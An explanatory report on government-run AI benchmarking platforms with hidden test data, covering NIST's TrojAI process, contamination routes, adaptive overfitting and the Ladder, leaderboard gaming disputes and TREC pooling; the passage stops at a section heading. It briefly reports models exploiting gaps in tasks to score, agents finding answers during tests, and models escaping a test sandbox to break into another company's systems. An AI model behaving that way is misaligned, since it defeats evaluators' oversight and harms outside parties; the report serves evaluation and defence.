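# Government-run AI benchmarking platforms with private test data

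## What a government-run hidden-data platform is, and what it would take to trust one

A government-run benchmarking platform is a service that a public body uses to test other people's AI systems. The public body holds test material, such as exam questions, photographs or medical scans, and the correct answers. Developers submit their systems without seeing any of this, and staff run the systems, score the output and publish a table of results. Public agencies have tested speech and face recognition in roughly this way for decades.

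*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with a metric, which a research community adopts for comparing methods. The data are usually split into training data and test data. Developers adjust a system until its output fits the training examples, then use the test examples to check whether what it learned carries over to new cases. The score means little if the system has already seen the test examples. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through it and the other by using the answer key, so nobody can tell them apart from the mark alone.

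Large language models made this problem common, because developers train them on much of the internet, where researchers publish benchmarks. In an early example from 2023, GPT-4 solved all ten of a set of older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, interpret this as a sign of memorisation. The obvious remedy is to keep the test away from developers. Held-out data are examples that an evaluator uses only to score finished systems. Sequestered data are held-out data that the evaluator keeps under its own control, often for years and after the results are published.

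### One submission, from start to finish

TrojAI, a leaderboard hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has detailed rules that show how a hidden-data platform works. Entrants write programs to detect AI models that have been poisoned during training so that they misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Each item in the hidden test set is a trained AI model, and the entrant's program must return the probability that it is poisoned.

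A team first registers an account with NIST, whose staff ignore files from any other address, according to NIST's *Submission*. The team then packs its program into a container, a single file that holds the software and everything it needs to run. NIST's *System Architecture* describes a trial server where the team can first test the container on a small public dataset for up to 30 minutes. For the official run, the team shares the file through Google Drive. NIST's server checks the drive every few minutes and queues any new container. Teams must wait a set period between runs.

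When the container's turn comes, the server copies it into a virtual machine with no network connection, where the program can read the test data but not change them. The server calls the program once per item and stops when the items run out or after 36 hours. It suppresses the program's log output, which could easily be used to leak the hidden data.

Then comes the score. Write *y* = 1 for a poisoned model and *y* = 0 for a clean one, and let *p* be the probability the program gave. The penalty for that item, known as cross-entropy loss, is

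−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

and the final score is the average over all items, with lower being better. A program that answers 0.95 for a poisoned model loses about 0.05. If the model was in fact clean, the same answer costs about 3.0, so bluffing is expensive. Where the program gives no answer at all, NIST fills in 0.5, which costs about 0.69 either way. The average goes on a public leaderboard, where NIST also lists the run time, the time of execution and any errors.

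All this protects the evaluator's data, but it requires the developer to hand over a working system, which companies that sell access to large language models often don't want to do. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) sorts the alternatives by who has to trust whom. If the company keeps the model and the evaluator sends it questions over the internet, the evaluator has to trust the company. Truong and colleagues point out that every such call gives the company the full question, which someone there could store and later train on.

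### Four kinds of host

"Government benchmark" is a loose phrase. It can cover four arrangements, and they are open to different pressures.

In a state-hosted platform, public employees hold the data and run the machines. TrojAI works this way, as does the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform for many kinds of AI model. NIST (2026) describes its role in AITE as that of a "neutral 3rd party". Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST's older face recognition tests as high, largely because a government institute has no commercial stake in who wins. But the institute's staff have superiors who can give them orders.

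A government can also fund a platform that a university runs. For example, the US National Institutes of Health fund the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, which the University of Chicago hosts. A minister who dislikes a result can't simply tell a professor to withhold it, but the ministry can let the grant run out, which takes longer and attracts less notice.

Professional societies also run tests. The Radiological Society of North America has organised contests in reading medical scans since 2017. A society has expert members who can label difficult cases, but it usually has to find volunteers and sponsors for each round, and some sponsors may sell the products being tested.

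The remaining hosts are private. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, runs a set of leaderboards called SEAL on undisclosed test sets. Truong and colleagues see a conflict because the training data Scale supplies to clients may resemble the tests it then uses to rank those clients. A private host is harder for a government to silence than a government-run one, but large customers can pressure it more easily.

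Real platforms mix these. AITE accepts datasets from outside "data providers", so the state may own the machines while somebody else wrote the questions.

### What to hide and what to show

Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the test. Truong and colleagues try to address this by dividing a benchmark into content, which they want kept private, and design, which they want made public. Content includes the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the formula that combines the item scores into one number. Design is the ability the test is meant to measure and the evidence that the scores track it.

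Their model is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps its live questions confidential but publishes the test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades, so parents can judge whether the exam is sensible without seeing the live questions.

The argument for private content comes from economics. A developer that knows exactly what earns points benefits from focusing narrowly on those things, but it benefits less if part of the scoring rule is random or unknown. Truong and colleagues review a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which the evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. A developer that dislikes risk then spreads its effort across everything the evaluator might reward. Truong and colleagues admit that this result depends on the assumptions. In other models secrecy backfires, for instance when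 the evaluator does not know what developers believe about the hidden rule, and some developers can gain an advantage by pooling what they learn from their scores.

A later simulation by some of the same researchers also had mixed results. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six model makers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders and 51 groups of customers. They compared benchmarks whose items and weightings were public with benchmarks that kept both private. Privacy narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. These results are best read as a source of hypotheses, which is how the researchers present them, because they set the customers' needs by hand.

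The argument for making the design public is that outsiders otherwise couldn't tell if a leaderboard presented as a ranking of general intelligence mostly measured coding ability.

Truong and colleagues count the scoring rule as content, which should stay private, but elsewhere they list scoring criteria among the things to publish. TrojAI publishes its scoring formula and hides only the test items and answers. That seems better for a public body, because a company that gets a bad score from the state will reasonably want to know how the state calculated it.

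Truong and colleagues also discuss two positions that reject the compromise. Advocates of full openness would publish everything, including the answers, and constantly add new questions to deal with leaks. They think hiding any part of a test invites bias, weakens outside oversight and favours whoever has inside access. Advocates of full secrecy reply that models can now memorise almost anything, so only a closed test still gives a reliable signal, which matters more to them than letting others reproduce the result.

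Full openness is hard to sustain because someone has to keep writing good questions faster than developers absorb the old ones, which is slow and expensive in fields like medicine. But its supporters have a reasonable objection to private benchmarks, which Wohnig and colleagues say "shift epistemic authority to the curator", who alone controls access, updates and scoring. As a partial answer, they propose delayed publication. The evaluator keeps questions secret while they are in use, then retires and publishes a share of them each round so that outsiders can see what the test was like.

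Full secrecy is harder to defend for a government than for a company, since the public is supposed to be able to hold the government to account. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration recently declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. That refusal keeps the scheme's design secret as well as its test content. Canada's AI safety institute has argued for nearly the opposite, in a piece summarised by UK AISI, its British counterpart. The Canadian institute asks evaluators to state their purpose and methods openly and to withhold only sensitive details, such as datasets on chemical or biological hazards.

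### How a platform can fail

Contamination means that a model gets information about the answers by some route other than using the ability being tested. In an example from Angulo and colleagues, a model that has read the published case reports behind a hospital's private test questions can recall the diagnosis without working it out. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, and Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test set closes only one of five such routes.

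Gaming a benchmark means raising a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous chatbots, and published only the strongest. Models can do something similar on their own. NIST calls it cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it.

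Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. For example, an agency that depends on companies to volunteer their models might quietly drop the tests on which those companies do badly.

Political control means that officials outside the evaluator decide what it tests, finds or publishes. By June 2026, the Trump administration had reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Such control can happen without a request from the companies, so even an evaluator fully independent of industry would be exposed to it.

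Durability is a platform's ability to keep its funding, staff, fresh data and right to publish over the years and through changes of government. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the same Commerce Department body had no permanent leader by November 2026.

### Six questions to ask of any platform

A government-run evaluator is not necessarily independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) say an independent evaluator must be able to use its own judgement and report its findings without undue influence from developers or from whoever supplies its computers and data. It must also be able to run and repeat the tests and keep operating over time. Adan and colleagues found that designing a test is not enough to make an evaluator independent. In a 2025 international exercise, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud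 and phishing, but there is no record of Kenya running the models. Across twelve African evaluation projects, groups that designed a test without controlling the infrastructure behind it had at most partial independence.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, make a related complaint about the most advanced AI developers. Because these companies hold the models, logs and data, they largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public gets to see. These concerns come down to six questions, which can be put to every platform, old or new:

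1. Who holds the data? Anyone with a copy of the answers can leak them, on purpose or by accident.
2. Where does the system run? On the evaluator's machines the questions stay put. On the developer's machines they have already left the building.
3. Who may submit, and how often? A narrow entry rule can shut out small developers. A loose one gives everybody more chances to learn about the hidden data from the scores that come back.
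4. Who pays? Whether the money is a fee from the companies on test, a research grant or a line in the national budget, somebody can withdraw it.
5. Who decides on publication? For AITE, NIST's *AITE Overview* promises results for all submitted systems, with the names of the organisations that sent them in. If developers can pull a bad score instead, the table will flatter them.
6. What happened when the platform came under strain? The strain might be a leak, a budget cut, a new government or a large company unhappy with its ranking. The other answers can come from a rulebook, but this one needs a track record, and the newest platforms have hardly had time to build one.

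## How much protection hidden test data gives

Secrecy protects a benchmark against only some problems. Angulo and colleagues claim that a private test set closes only one of five routes of contamination. That is slightly too strong, but their taxonomy, published in August 2026, helps show what a public evaluator gains by keeping its test data secret.

### Five routes to the answers

In direct contamination, the familiar kind, test items end up in the training data, and the remedy is to hold them out. The copy needn't be exact. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level, even though software that looks for matching strings of words would have missed the overlap.

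In derivative contamination, the questions stay secret but the developer has the documents used to write them, such as the published case reports behind a hospital's private questions, mentioned earlier. Angulo and colleagues recommend recording where each question came from. They also suggest writing questions that can only be answered by combining several documents.

Suppose a question asks a model to predict which gene causes a disease, using only the evidence that scientists had some years ago. If researchers found the gene before the model's training ended, the model may simply recall the discovery from its training data. This problem, called temporal contamination, can occur even if the evaluator wrote the question yesterday. Evaluators can avoid it by asking about matters that were still unresolved when training ended, but they usually have to take the developer's word for that date.

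Sometimes a test item is new but its pattern is very common in the training data. Angulo and colleagues call this distributional contamination. They cite Mirzadeh and colleagues, who found that models with high scores on mathematical word problems often failed once the researchers changed the names and numbers or added an irrelevant clause. An evaluator can check for this by scoring a model on both original and altered questions and reporting the difference. The evaluator can also publish the procedure that generates the questions, so anyone can produce new ones.

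The fifth type is acquired contamination, in which the model finds the answers during the test. A coding agent might discover the correct repair in a project's saved version history, or search the web and find the benchmark with its answers. Evaluators can clean the test environment, cut the network connection and read the logs afterwards. These measures can fail against a capable system. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into another company's systems. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to monitor the sandbox's boundary from outside as well.

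Hiding the test data does not prevent distributional contamination, because a secret question can still follow a common pattern. It can make temporal contamination worse, because if an evaluator keeps the same secret questions for five years, the answers may be published in that time.

The other two types depend on whether the evaluator is hiding only the test or also its source material. If a public body builds a test from unpublished material, such as visa photographs or hospital scans, developers can't collect the sources and models can't look up the test or its sources on the web. So the claim holds for questions that experts wrote from public documents and then kept private, but less well for tests built on private records, which governments have in unusually large numbers.

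The taxonomy covers only leaks of answer information. It omits evaluation awareness, in which a model identifies its input as a likely test. This can distort a score without any leak.

### What evaluators disclose

Readers of published scores can rarely tell which of the five types of contamination were possible. Angulo and colleagues asked two outside coders to examine 41 documents: 12 system cards (developers' reports on their own models), 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party evaluations. For the first capability score in each document, the coders looked for eight kinds of information, including what the evaluator had done about each type of contamination. Of the 38 documents left after exclusions, none addressed all five types, and only 5% gave full information about direct contamination.

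The coders often disagreed. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items, with a median of 0.21. When one coder later repeated some of the work, the kappa between their new and earlier answers was 0.84.

The low kappa values are partly a statistical artifact, because kappa falls towards zero when both coders answer "absent" almost every time, even if they nearly always agree. For derivative contamination, kappa was 0.00 although the coders agreed on 79% of the documents. The share of documents with full information is zero however the disagreements are settled.

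The figures for acquired contamination are much less reliable. The coders agreed on only 55% of documents, and many of their disputes were about whether the category applied. The published rate of 5% is based on a single document, but resolving every dispute as generously as possible would raise it to 45%. The audit is therefore weak evidence about how many evaluators guard against models finding answers during a run, though it is good evidence that they neglect derivative contamination.

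### Questions sent to a closed model

Hiding test data prevents even direct contamination only if the questions also stay secret during the test. They don't when the evaluator tests a closed model through an API, which lets outside software use a model running on the company's own machines, because each call sends the company a full question. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, where a student leaves remembering a few questions at most.

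Balloccu and colleagues (2024), cited by Angulo and colleagues, estimated that researchers testing closed models through web interfaces had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. The estimate counts samples that the companies running those models could have kept, and doesn't show that they trained on them.

A developer that sees the test questions could use them to inflate the score of its next model, though not of the first model to take the test. The developer doesn't receive the answer key, but it could pay experts to answer the questions or have a stronger model do so. The questions alone also reveal the test's subjects and format.

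In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues tried to measure how much a model gains from training on Chatbot Arena data. They fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different shares of that data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tasks were limited.

LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items marked by an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen in live voting by people. The objection seems fair, but a government's hidden test is usually a fixed set too, so the experiment is more worrying for government evaluators than for Chatbot Arena.

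Test operators can replace questions after use. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards go further and block models that may already have been exposed to the prompts through an API. Operators can also run the test inside a secure enclave, hardware that runs a model on the test data without letting either owner see the other's material.

### How repeated attempts exploit luck

Even if an evaluator never releases its test questions, each score it reports reveals a little about the hidden answers. A developer who submits repeatedly can use these scores to fit a system to the hidden test set, which is called adaptive overfitting.

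It helps to start with plain luck. Take a test of 3,000 yes/no items and a system whose true accuracy is 90%. Its measured score will vary with the particular items in the test, and the standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 3,000) ≈ 0.0055

or about 0.55 percentage points. Now suppose a developer submits three equally good systems whose errors are independent, and reports only the best score. On average that score will be about 0.46 points too high. With 100 such systems the figure is about 1.4 points. In practice one developer's systems tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the real bias is smaller.

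The gain from this kind of luck grows slowly with the number of attempts. Using the returned scores to design the next submission is much more effective. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows this with an attack that requires no ability at the task.

Suppose a competitor fills in 300 answer sheets for the same 3,000 items by tossing a coin. Every sheet has a true accuracy of 50%, and the luckiest will score about 52.6%. The competitor keeps the sheets that scored at least 50% and, for each item, takes the answer that most of those sheets gave. Each of these sheets agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The combined sheet will score about 57%. With 3,000 coin-toss sheets it would score about 71%, but it would still get 50% on new items.

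With *n* test items and *k* submissions, picking the luckiest system inflates the score by an amount that grows like √(log *k* / *n*), while the attack inflates it by an amount that grows like √(*k* / *n*). Putting the system in a container doesn't prevent the attack, because a program can include a rule that gives an arbitrary but repeatable answer to each item.

Most developers change a setting, resubmit, and keep the change if the score goes up. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a particle-physics contest that adjusted its parameters semi-automatically in this way. The team led the public leaderboard but fell to eighth place on data not used for the earlier scores.

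Small test sets are the most vulnerable to repeated attempts. By 2024 the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). If 10,000 systems with independent errors each had a true score of 50% on such a test, the highest score would be about 69% by luck alone. Real entries share many of their errors, so this overstates the danger, but a high score can still mean little after that many attempts.

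### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to return less information. Their method, the Ladder, keeps one number on display for each competitor: the lowest error rate so far. The organiser first chooses a step size, written η, and then does the following:

1. Run the new submission on the hidden items and compute its error rate.
2. Compare this with the error rate on display.
3. If the new one is lower by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it.
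4. Otherwise, display the old number again.

Suppose a competitor's displayed error rate is 10%, and it changes only when a submission improves on it by more than one percentage point. A submission with 9.4% errors leaves the display at 10%, while one with 8.7% errors changes it to 9%. A competitor using the coin-toss attack learns very little, because most of the attack's submissions don't change the displayed rate.

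The mathematical guarantee comes from a counting argument. Error rates lie between 0 and 1 and every change must exceed η, so the displayed score can change only about 1/η times. This limits the number of feedback histories a competitor can receive. Each new submission can depend only on the feedback so far, so Blum and Hardt can count all the possible submissions and apply the laws of probability to all of them at once.

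They define the leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the number on display and the true error rate of the best submission so far. With a suitable step size, this is very likely to stay below

*C* × ∛(log(*kn*) / *n*)

where *C* is a constant. The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so even a very persistent competitor gains little. No method can do better than an error of order √(log *k* / *n*).

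The guarantee is weak for small tests. With 3,000 items and 100 submissions, the cube root alone is about 16 percentage points, and halving it would take roughly eight times as many items. The Ladder did much better in practice. When Blum and Hardt ran 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest through a version that sets its own step size, the rankings were very close to the originals. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later improved the guarantee with a randomised version whose error shrinks like *n* to the power −0.4 instead of −1/3.

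Other researchers found weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that allows severe overfitting when the test sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds, so an organiser has to know who holds each account.

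Honest developers also lose out, because they may make a real improvement of half a point and see no change. A public evaluator could find that awkward to defend to a company that has paid for the work.

### What fresh tests found

Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting might often be mild even without the Ladder, because a developer who uses the test only to check whether a new system is well ahead of the old one is in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

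Two studies in 2019 looked for overfitting to test data and found surprisingly little. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Kaggle scores every submission on two hidden sets. Competitors see their scores on one set during the contest, and scores on the other decide the winner. If competitors had overfitted to the first set, their scores on the second should have been clearly worse.

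Roelofs and colleagues found that most of the contests they studied showed little adaptive overfitting, in which repeated submissions become tuned to the public test data. In the most popular contest scored on accuracy, which drew more than 35,000 submissions, scores on the public and private test data were almost identical. Among the top 10% of entries in the four largest such contests, the two scores differed by at most about one percentage point. The exceptions had small test sets, one with just 90 public items, or had not split their data randomly. The researchers suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, but call for broader investigation before treating this as a rule.

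Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image-recognition systems for almost a decade. They gathered 10,000 new pictures from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and had workers check the labels by the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures than on the original test, and the best system dropped from 83% to 72%.

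Despite its size, the drop doesn't fit the pattern expected from overfitting. If developers had been tuning to the old pictures, later systems should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning, but they lost slightly less. The ranking of the systems also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest candidate pictures.

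Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then traced much of the drop to how the test set was rebuilt. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the two sets by how readily people accepted each picture's label. Engstrom and colleagues measured this again and corrected for a statistical bias in the matching. This left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

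Later accounts have mostly accepted the reassuring result. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls it deeply surprising and stresses that the rankings held up. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) raises more concern, showing contests in which public and final scores diverged. But it deliberately includes the contests with the largest gaps, so it shows that overfitting happens but not how common it is.

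This evidence suggests that a public evaluator's large hidden test can remain useful after a lot of ordinary use. It is much weaker evidence about large language models, because the systems in the 2019 studies hadn't learned from most of the internet, so contamination was a smaller worry. Unlike adaptive overfitting, which mostly left rankings unchanged, contamination may also change the order of systems. Angulo and colleagues cite a machine-translation study by Kocyigit and colleagues in which contamination inflated scores about 2.5 times as much for a model with 8 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion.

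### Picking the best run

The same studies describe mostly ordinary behaviour, but a more extreme case occurred in the annual ImageNet contest, which allowed two submissions a week to the test server. ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company, had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 47.

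Baidu had reported a record error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft (The Register, 2015). Its 0.22-point lead over Google is hard to interpret because Baidu had made four times as many attempts as the rules allowed. *Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015) reports that the organisers said the breach gave the team a potentially significant advantage.

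AIwire (2015) printed a defence by Ren Wu, a member of the team. He took the limit to apply to each person, so that the five people who wrote the team's paper could together have submitted about 260 times. According to the South China Morning Post, Baidu said publicly after its own inquiry that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and it dismissed an employee it did not name.

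Baidu broke a rule, but Meta had the organisers' permission to test its 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. To see how much such private testing helps, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that picks the higher of two noisy ratings benefits from the noise.

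The organisers had the stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 private versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical response, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width and didn't use the site's rating method. LMArena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes arrive.

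Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

Arena still lets companies privately test several versions before release and withdraw them, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026. If a company releases one of these versions, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. This is a sensible correction for a site with a constant supply of voters, but a government test with a fixed set of hidden items cannot correct a lucky score until the evaluator writes new items.

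### Randomness as a deterrent

Economists and computer scientists have studied whether less predictable scoring discourages gaming. Truong and colleagues draw on a 2020 paper by Braverman and Garg about automated decisions in which the people being judged can change their features, at some cost, to get a better result. Braverman and Garg measure efficiency as the accuracy of the decisions minus the cost of those changes, and they show that the most efficient system must include some randomness. They doubt that keeping the rules secret would be enough, because information about them tends to leak over time.

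Truong and colleagues apply this to AI testing, with the developer in place of the person being judged. The randomness would come from a hidden test set that keeps changing, so the same model could score differently on a second try. A developer would then gain less from tuning its model to any particular set of questions.

The random-weights model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer supports the same conclusion under narrower conditions. It assumes that the developer dislikes risk and also knows more than the evaluator about its own strengths. AI companies may not dislike risk. First place on a leaderboard brings far more attention than second, so a company might be willing to gamble on one set of weights.

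Drawing test items at random also lets developers benefit again from reporting only their best run. On a fixed test, a system that always gives the same answers gets the same score on every submission. If the evaluator draws 3,000 new items each time, the 90% system from the earlier example gets a slightly different score on each attempt, and a developer that submits it 100 times and reports the best result gains about 1.4 points without improving the system. An evaluator that changes its questions therefore needs to publish every result or limit the number of attempts. NIST's face recognition tests limit attempts by making developers wait four months between submissions.

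## Shared tasks: DARPA's evaluations and TREC

US research agencies began to insist on common test data and an outside scorer in the 1980s, after they stopped trusting language researchers' claims about their own systems. In this arrangement, called a shared task, many teams attempt the same problem on the same data and one organiser scores them all. The longest-running example is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has used since 1992 to test search systems. Most of its tests are new each year, and NIST opens them to other researchers afterwards.

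### Why funders wanted an outside scorer

By 1964 the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had been funding machine translation research for about a decade. In April of that year their joint working group set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories (Hutchins 1996). ALPAC reported in 1966 that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help, and that none was likely to do so soon. Pierce later attacked speech recognition research in similar terms.

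Money for both fields became scarce. The linguist Mark Liberman, who worked at Bell Labs in the 1980s, says US funding fell to zero, though according to the translation company Pangeanic, some machine translation projects continued, notably at Wayne State University. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, also paid for speech research in the early 1970s before losing patience with it.

Charles Wayne of DARPA restarted the funding in the mid-1980s by making evaluation the centre of the programme. Church, who took part in these events and admired Wayne, argues in *A tribute to Charles Wayne* (2017) that this answered Pierce's charge of "glamour and deceit", and that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) recall that researchers used to declare every problem in their last proposal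 solved and then ask for money to attack something harder. Before Church wrote a 1988 paper on labelling words by part of speech, people told him that this problem was solved, along with the rest of syntax.

Liberman calls Wayne's remedy the common task method. DARPA's programme published a detailed plan for each evaluation in advance. NIST wrote the scoring software and gave it to everyone. Teams shared the same training data, while NIST held back the data for the final test. Liberman says some researchers complained that it was like being in first grade again, but that the method let funders see progress and teams measure their ideas between official tests.

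Church and Hestness think shared tasks have left the field better off. Before shared tasks, they write, reviewers at computational linguistics conferences tended to give high marks to papers from their own school of thought. They now worry about "mindless metrics", where a paper needs a better number and nobody asks why the number improved.

### One year of TREC

In 1991 Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, built a large collection of documents for a DARPA programme and suggested opening it to outsiders. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) report in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* that the first TREC offered about 750,000 documents. Before that, the largest collection in common use had about 12,000.

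TREC consists of tracks, each with its own task, such as searching video or answering medical questions. NIST's *TREC Lingo* describes the yearly cycle, which for a traditional search task goes roughly like this:

1. In spring, the organisers give registered teams the documents, some practice topics and instructions. A topic is a statement of what somebody wants to find out.
2. Near the deadline, the organisers release new topics. Teams usually have two or three weeks to run their systems on them.
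3. Each team sends back one or more runs. A run is the system's output, for example its 1,000 best documents for each topic, in order.
4. NIST pools the documents that the runs ranked highest, and assessors judge whether each one is relevant to the topic.
5. Teams receive their scores in early autumn, write up their methods and meet in November.
6. Early the next year NIST publishes the papers. Other researchers can then get the topics, judgments and runs under a simple data-sharing agreement.

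According to Soboroff and Awad's *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (2026), most of the assessors are retired intelligence analysts. They do their judging after the systems have run, so there is no answer key to leak before the deadline, which is stronger protection than keeping one on a locked server.

The test is also less secure because teams run their systems on their own machines and have the topics for weeks, so a person could read the documents and improve the results by hand. TREC allows this but classifies any run with human help as "manual" and warns against comparing it carelessly with automatic runs. NIST largely has to trust teams to label their runs honestly.

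### What pooling misses

Assessors can't read 750,000 documents for every topic, so they judge only a pool of them. Each team lists its runs in order of preference, and NIST takes the same number of runs from each team. The pool for each topic consists of the top-ranked documents from those runs. The scoring software treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, each contribute their top three documents on one topic. The pool contains documents 1 to 6, and the assessor judges 1, 2, 4 and 6 relevant. A year later, somebody tests a new system, D, on the same data. D returns document 1 and two relevant documents that nobody has judged.

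| System | Top three documents | Relevant according to the judgments | Actually relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| B | 2, 4, 5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| C | 1, 4, 6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| D | 1, 7, 8 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

System D is as good as C but comes last. Its measured precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, is 33% when it should be 100%. Measured recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds, is wrong for every system. System A appears to have found two of four relevant documents, but there are at least six.

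Justin Zobel, a computer scientist, measured this bias in 1998. He scored each contributing run twice, once with all the judgments and once without the relevant documents that only that run had found. In the example, removing document 6 would lower C from three out of three to two. The effect was much smaller on real TREC data. Soboroff and Awad report that the relevant documents that only one run had found raised that run's average precision by 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most in the 1996 test, and by 2.2% on average in the 1994 test.

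Those figures suggest that a newcomer could get a nearly fair score from old judgments, at least if it resembled the systems of the time. But Zobel removed the finds of only one run. Teams often submit several similar runs, so removing everything that only one team had found would be a harder test. The results also depend on deep pools. In 2005 NIST found that when the pool was shallow for the size of the collection, documents of one common type filled it, and systems good at finding other types got unfairly low scores. NIST has since tried several cheaper ways to choose documents for judging, but Soboroff and Awad say that each can bias the results towards the systems that took part, create practical difficulties, or both.

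In search and in other fields, an evaluator that builds its answer key from the output of existing systems risks marking down a new system for correct answers that the others missed.

### Opening the test afterwards

A one-time test also avoids most adaptive overfitting, since teams get their official scores only after the deadline. Once the data are public, outsiders can check the test. Zobel could measure the pooling bias because NIST had released its judgments. By contrast, NIST keeps the images in its face recognition tests private, so outsiders must rely much more on NIST to find mistakes in the data.

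Releasing an old test makes it much less useful for measuring language models. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* reports that every major language model Kaggle staff had tested had learned the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets in detail. TREC's old collections are similarly public.

Sequestration is better for measuring how far systems have improved, because an evaluator can run this year's system on the same images as one from five years ago. TREC's tests change every year, and the organisers of one track forbade comparisons with earlier years for that reason. Researchers can still test newer systems on an old collection. In 1997, Buckley, Singhal and Mitra ran successive versions of their search system on the 1992 data and found average gains of 20% to 25% a year. But the 1992 answers were available by then, so the gains might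 partly come from tuning to them.

Organizers also have to pay for a fresh test every year. Sequestered data can be used for a long time, provided they stay secret and still resemble what systems process in practice.

### Making a high score worth less

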